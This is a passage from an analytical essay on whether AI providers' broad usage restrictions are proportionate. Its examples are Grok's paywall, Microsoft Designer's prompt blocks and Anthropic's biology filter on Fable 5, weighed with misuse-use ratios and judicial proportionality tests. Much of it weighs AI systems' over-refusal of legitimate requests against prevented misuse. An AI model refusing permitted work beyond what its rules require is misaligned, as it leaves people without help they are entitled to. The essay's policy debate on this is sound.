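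Emergency limits also need an expiry date, so that the provider has to decide whether the reasons for them still hold. Otherwise, a restriction continues until somebody takes the trouble to remove it, and the users it harms may have little influence. OpenAI could have set a date for reviewing its pause on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. without promising to end the pause.

A provider could schedule reviews of a filter on dangerous abilities according to how quickly other models improve. Anthropic's first criterion compares a bypass with the tools available at the time, so the same bypass becomes less serious as those tools improve. Since AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, a review every 3 or 4 months would be sensible. The provider could still keep the filter if no comparable tool had appeared.

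### Precision requires knowing more about people

To treat users differently, a provider has to tell them apart, usually by identifying them or watching what they do. OpenAI could pause videos of King without knowing anything about its users. A rule that allowed teachers to make such videos would require OpenAI to find out who was a teacher and perhaps check how they used the videos.

Anthropic's security programme shows how much monitoring a looser filter can involve. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping their data. The current rules exempt some of these organisations, but most participants must let Anthropic keep their data. By default, the programme also requires that people be able to review conversations that automated systems flag. Most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers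 Claude, can't yet join because Bedrock doesn't support such reviews.

OpenAI faces the same difficulty. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*, the company has said it may put extra limits on some capabilities when it can't see how customers use them. A hospital's security team may therefore have to choose between a model that will analyse an attack and a contract that keeps its data private.

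Anthropic is working on a partial solution called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated monitoring would run on prompts and answers that stay on computers the customer controls, so Anthropic wouldn't have to store them. This could make the choice much easier for a large company, but it is less likely to help an independent researcher, because Anthropic describes the system as one for eligible organisations.

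There is a good case for preferring a blunt rule that lets users stay anonymous. It creates no new collection of passports that thieves could steal or a government could demand. Because the rule is the same for everyone, a provider has less room to favour large customers or punish critics, and people without accepted documents lose no more than anyone else.

A restriction on everyone can severely hinder a few people, such as toxicologists, who can't get an exemption by proving that their work is legitimate. It may also protect privacy less than it seems to. Anthropic already scans every request to its recent Opus models, and it launched Fable 5 with compulsory data retention. People who accept that much monitoring may reasonably want something in return.

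A provider can filter most users' requests without identifying them and offer trusted access to those who need more. Only applicants then have to identify themselves. This works well if the filter is narrow, because most people then have a real choice about whether to apply. If the provider keeps widening it, more people have to show a passport to do ordinary work, and the provider can answer complaints by pointing to the trusted access programme.

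## When is restricting everyone proportionate?

Even with trusted access, the general filter still applies to most users, so the provider has to decide how strict it should be. The provider can compare the harm a restriction prevents with the legitimate use it blocks. Courts use a separate test when governments limit people's rights, and that test can reveal mistakes that this comparison would not.

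### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell recommend estimating two ratios to assess the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from a system's misuse with the total value of its legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares a measure's effect on misuse with its effect on legitimate use.

- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)
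- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuse caught ÷ share of legitimate use caught) × (average effect on the misuse caught ÷ average effect on the legitimate use caught)

Multiplying the two gives the harm a measure prevents divided by the value it destroys, so a measure that scores above 1 does more good than harm. One sentence in their paper inverts the Targetedness Ratio, putting legitimate use in the numerator. The formula is evidently what they meant, because they also write that a high ratio makes a measure more desirable.

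Harm and value include effects on people who never use the system. For example, Anderljung and Hazell warn that if developers deny academics access to the leading models for fear of misuse, society will find it harder to discover those models' flaws.

In the earlier invented example, 1,000 of a million requests were misuse. Tightening the filter blocked another 9 per cent of the misuse (90 requests) and another 2.5 per cent of the legitimate requests (24,975). That is about 278 wrongful refusals for each extra misuse caught, so tightening reduces total harm only if the average misuse does more than about 278 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

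This break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Decision | How many times worse than a wrong refusal a misuse must be |
|---|---|
| Introduce the loose filter | 6 |
| Tighten it | 278 |
| Tighten it, if half the misuse moves to an equally harmful substitute | 555 |
| Tighten it, if blocked users get a fallback answer worth 80% of the original | 56 |
| Tighten it, with both the substitute and the fallback | 111 |

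The fallback rows assume that the weaker model is no use to an abuser. If it gives some help, the break-even point is higher.

A provider should assess each tightening separately. Suppose a misuse does 100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The tight filter prevents harm equal to 99,000 wrong refusals and causes 29,970, so it is much better than no filter. But the loose filter prevents harm equal to 90,000 wrong refusals and causes only 4,995, so its net benefit is greater by about 16,000. A provider that compared the tight filter only with no filter would wrongly choose the tight one.

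### The four questions judges ask

British judges use a proportionality test when a public authority limits a right protected by the European Convention on Human Rights. Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, traces the leading version to a case about shutting an Iranian bank out of London's financial markets. Reed, who is president of the UK Supreme Court, set out four questions in that case:

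- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
- Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
- Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
- Do the effects on people's rights outweigh the importance of the aim, given how much the measure will contribute to it?

The last question matters because the others all start from the purpose of the measure. Reed cites Canadian chief justice Beverley McLachlin, who pointed out that only this final balancing takes full account of the damage to individuals and groups. A measure could still be disproportionate even if the government had a vital aim and no less restrictive way to achieve it.

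A general rule can be proportionate even if it treats some people harshly. According to Reed, the European Court of Human Rights accepts that states may adopt rules that apply regardless of the facts of each case, even if they produce some "individual hard cases". By that standard, a filter would not be disproportionate just because it ruined one toxicologist's project.

Judges give the authority's view more weight if it has the relevant expertise and considered the issues carefully. They don't simply replace its decision with their own. In 2023, two High Court judges applied the test to British sanctions and dismissed both challenges, according to a later judgment published by The National Archives.

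The proportionality test binds states, but it binds private companies only in some settings. A Microsoft Designer user couldn't sue Microsoft under Britain's Human Rights Act over a blocked prompt. The EU's Digital Services Act, however, requires online platforms such as X to act proportionately when they enforce their restrictions on what users post. It is less clear how far that duty extends to a chatbot that isn't part of a social network.

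A government that orders a restriction can be bound by proportionality even when the company isn't. Nolan reported in January 2026 that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, was open to a complete ban on X because of Grok. A ban would have stopped millions of people who had never asked Grok for a picture from posting there, and judges could have asked why the government hadn't demanded a filter first.

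Companies can use the four questions to judge a restriction even when the law doesn't require them to. A company's restriction usually burdens customers less than a government's burdens citizens, because customers can go to a competitor. That difference shrinks if all the leading providers block the same things.

### Designer's filters

Microsoft tightened Designer's prompt filters in January 2024, before it knew whether the tool had been used to make the fake pictures of Taylor Swift. Preventing sexual fakes of real people was an important aim, and closing known loopholes helped achieve it.

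The filter probably also blocked some harmless prompts. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell predicted that prompt filters for images would catch many more innocent requests than harmful ones, for instance by blocking any prompt with the phrase "breast stroke". But a swimming coach whose poster is blocked can usually reword the prompt or use another generator, while a woman can't undo the publication of a fake nude. The January filter could therefore have blocked hundreds of harmless prompts for each fake it prevented and still been worthwhile.

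The case for the filter is weaker if most of the abusers switched to another generator. The 4chan users competing to make these pictures had several to choose from, so some of them probably did.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene later in what they call the Misuse Chain, which runs from getting a capability to misusing it, causing harm and facing a response. Those intervening can then be more precise because they know what an abuser has made and how it is being used. In the Swift case, X left one post up for about 17 hours. Removing it within minutes would have prevented much of the harm without blocking any prompts. But Microsoft didn't control X, and faster removal wouldn't have helped women whose pictures circulated in private groups, so Microsoft had good reason to act on its own service.

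Microsoft's March 2024 list of blocked prompts, which included "pro choice", is much harder to defend. If Shane Jones was right about ChatGPT's safeguards, Microsoft could have used a less intrusive measure.

### Grok's paywall

Misuse of Grok was so common in January 2026 that almost any restriction would have looked better than none. A paywall selects users by whether they will pay, which may have little to do with whether they are abusers. In the earlier invented example, the paywall kept out 80 per cent of abusers and 95 per cent of ordinary users. The ratio of these two figures is 0.84, so the paywall was targeted slightly worse than random exclusion, which would give a ratio of 1. The loose filter in the other example has a ratio of 180.

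That paywall could still do more good than harm. Suppose the same percentages hold for requests, 41 per cent of requests are misuse, and each misuse does ten times as much harm as losing a legitimate edit. The Value Ratio is then about 7, and multiplying it by 0.84 gives almost 6, well above the break-even point of 1. These figures overstate the problem because they count every picture in the New York Times' estimate of sexualised images as misuse, but the result would stay above 1 even if the true share of misuse were much lower.

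This reasoning leaves out less intrusive measures. The paywall was better than doing nothing, but a filter like the one X announced five days later would probably have been less intrusive and more effective.

If xAI needed five days to build the filter, it could have stopped everyone from editing photographs of people until the filter was ready. Subscribers would have lost more than they did under the paywall, but free users would have lost less, and abusers could not have paid to continue. A restriction that covers more users can be more proportionate if it targets the harmful function more closely.

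Once the filter was in place, the paywall added little safety. X could still charge for image editing, as companies do for many features. It would have to show that the price was a proportionate response to abuse only if it presented the price as a safety measure.

### Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 because of what a very small number of users might do. It judged that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they "could not find anywhere else". The company also cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that capable abusers exist, though a state programme has its own scientists and more ways around a filter than one person does.

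With harm on this scale, the average harm per misuse depends almost entirely on the rare worst case. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the misuses a tighter filter stops would have led to a catastrophe 10 million times as bad as a wrong refusal, and that the rest would have done no harm. The average misuse is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, far above the break-even point of 278. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the average misuse is only 100 times as bad, which is below the break-even point, so tightening the filter isn't worthwhile.

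Nobody can measure such a chance accurately enough to tell these two cases apart. This uncertainty matters less with the fallback to a weaker model, which lowers the break-even point to 56 under the earlier assumptions, so the filter would pass in both cases. It would fail if the chance were 1 in a million, because the average would then be 10.

The possibility of a catastrophe can justify a very broad filter, but it can also justify almost any filter if nobody questions how likely the catastrophe is. Anthropic tested the model, so its assessment is more than speculation, but it chose the tests and interpreted the results itself. The system card's conclusion that Mythos 5 could not replace the few leading specialists also suggests that the danger had limits.

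Anthropic's strongest defence for June is that it had no narrower filter ready and would otherwise have had to delay the whole model. A critic could reply that a provider decides how much work to do before launch. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. More work on the biology filter might have produced a narrower one sooner, although testing takes time as well as staff.

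This defence became weaker once Anthropic retrained the filter in August. Going back to the June version would now be disproportionate unless the new filter turned out to miss many more dangerous requests. Anthropic still blocks much professional biology, which is easier to justify for people who can join the company's verification programme than for independent scientists who can't.

### How the answers could change

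The biology block depends on abusers having no good substitute. If an open-weight model became as useful for designing pathogens as Fable 5, a state laboratory could download it, and Anthropic's filter wouldn't slow the laboratory down. The filter might still stop less skilled people who couldn't run the new model. Anthropic would have to estimate how many dangerous users could run it and how many couldn't, and might reasonably keep a much narrower filter.

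The availability of other tools matters less for Grok, because an undressing app doesn't publish its pictures under a woman's own post. A filter on Grok could therefore be proportionate even if many abusers switched to another tool. X could also remove posted pictures, so it had less excuse than Microsoft for relying on restricting what users could create.

A restriction that was justified for a fortnight may be unjustified a year later, even if nobody has changed it. If the invented filter blocked 24,975 extra legitimate requests every month, it would block almost 300,000 in a year, while the harm it prevented each month would probably shrink as substitutes improved.

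Providers can loosen filters when they look for narrower rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives, partly because customers may now use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. The June filter had blocked legitimate users from finding vulnerabilities with the model, so it looks broader than necessary, at least in hindsight.

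### Is this collective punishment?

A user who loses a feature because of a stranger's conduct may call the restriction collective punishment. The law professor Daryl Levinson examined the general practice in "Collective Sanctions" (2003). Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, place him among scholars who emphasise the benefits of holding a group responsible, which gives its members a reason to watch one another beforehand and may lead them to identify the culprit afterwards. Grameen Bank used a similar idea when it lent to small groups of villagers who had to cover one another's missed payments.

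This argument works only if members of the group can influence or identify one another. It fits OpenAI's pressure on Latitude quite well, because Latitude could monitor its own players. It doesn't fit most chatbot users. Grameen's borrowers chose their groups, but a biologist who uses Claude doesn't know who else uses it, and restricting her questions doesn't help her stop any of them from seeking a weapon.

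Restricting everyone also does little to deter the abuser, who probably doesn't care whether strangers can still use the service. Some people trying to defeat Designer's safeguards as a game may even have seen a new restriction as a sign of success.

Dillbary and Miceli criticise much of this scholarship, including Levinson's discussion of criminal conspiracies, for neglecting the harm to innocent people. In their economic model, the enforcer chooses how many people to punish. If punishment seems to cost nothing and the enforcer ignores the harm to the innocent, it has no reason to spend money on finding the culprit, but investigation becomes worthwhile when punishment is costly.

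Dillbary and Miceli wrote about criminal law, but a provider that loses little when it wrongly refuses a request has a similar incentive. Their result helps explain why such a provider may choose a broader filter than its users would.

The usual reply to the charge of collective punishment is that filtering people's requests doesn't mean blaming them. Airport staff search every passenger without accusing any of them of carrying a bomb, and Anthropic doesn't accuse a student of planning an attack when it sends her question about viruses to another model. Both measures are meant to prevent harm, while punishment normally responds to something a person has done.

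That reply is right about most filters, though some providers have come close to blaming innocent users. Latitude's first filter automatically banned players for passages the model itself had written, and Microsoft warned Copilot Designer users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Anthropic's charge for some blocked requests may also feel like a small fine to an innocent biologist.

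A burden on innocent people needs a reason and a limit, even when nobody is blaming them. Dillbary and Miceli count police checkpoints as informal collective sanctions because they place a real burden on drivers who have done nothing wrong. Even someone who rejects that label could object if the police held every driver for a day to find one drunk driver. A ten-minute stop may be acceptable because it is short, treats drivers alike and has a clear purpose.

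Exclusion by nationality or ownership is harder to defend in this way because it singles out one group. Dillbary and Miceli warn that enforcers often discount the harm to minorities. A provider may likewise discount the harm to people it has excluded, since they are no longer customers and can't threaten to leave.

### Who should bear the risk of a mistake?

Providers that favour caution at launch argue that they can correct a wrong refusal later but can't reverse a biological attack. OpenAI describes its approach to biological research as conservative. This position is strongest for a new model whose abilities nobody fully understands, because the first evidence of misuse could be an attack.

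People who put civil liberties first would rather the provider acted against individuals it has reason to suspect than restricted everyone. Dillbary and Miceli begin with William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. No filter in the invented example comes near that ratio. The loose one misses 100 misuses and blocks 4,995 harmless requests, about 50 for every misuse it misses.

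Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, and a refused question is far less serious than a prison sentence. Applying his ratio to filters would rule out even very good ones. But his principle becomes more relevant as the burden on innocent users grows. Someone who loses a paid account, has to hand over a passport or can't do her job has a much stronger claim to an individual decision than someone who has to rephrase a joke.

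Users also object to restrictions they can't see. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports complaints from open-source developers that Anthropic's original hidden limit on AI development would widen the gap between large laboratories and independent groups. Anderljung and Hazell point out that secrecy can make a safeguard more effective, just as speed cameras work better if drivers don't know where they are. This conflicts with users' wish to see restrictions, but a provider can usually tell a user that it has blocked a request without revealing exactly how the filter works.

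Victims of sexual fakes, by contrast, often complain that providers do too little. Ashley St. Clair told Nolan that Grok's paywall put an "undue burden" on victims to report abusers and on the police to find them. Three US senators wanted Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Removal would have affected far more people than the paywall did, but the senators based their demand on the fact that the women pictured had never agreed to take any risk so that other people could edit photographs.

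People worried about censorship and advocates for victims agree on more than their arguments suggest. The former can support a filter that stops Grok from digitally undressing strangers in photos, and the latter don't need Microsoft to block the term "pro life". Better classifiers and faster removal of illegal pictures would help both groups.

People disagree about who should bear the burden when nobody knows whether a request is dangerous. A cautious provider puts it on the user. A civil libertarian accepts some additional risk to the public, and an advocate for victims asks why the public should bear that risk when the company earns the money. More data can narrow this disagreement, but it can't settle how many experiments would have to be lost to justify accepting a slightly higher chance of an epidemic.

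They also differ over whether to add up gains and losses at all. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff holds that enough small benefits to others can outweigh a serious harm to one person. A woman whose picture someone has sexualised may reply that no number of amusing edits gives strangers a right to do that. Anderljung and Hazell partly accept this kind of conclusion for tools designed to make explicit fakes of real people, which they think should preferably not exist. But they base this on the judgment that such tools do more harm than good, so they would have to reconsider if the benefits turned out to be large enough.

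Klyman observes that developers alone determine what counts as acceptable use of their models. A judge can ask a government why it imposed a restriction, but users often have to trust the company's account of the danger, the alternatives and the burden on users.

Reed's description of how judges treat lawmakers suggests how companies could earn some of that trust. Before imposing a broad restriction, a provider could publish the narrower measures it considered, why it rejected them, and what evidence would change its mind. Anthropic's August post about its biology filter did some of this.
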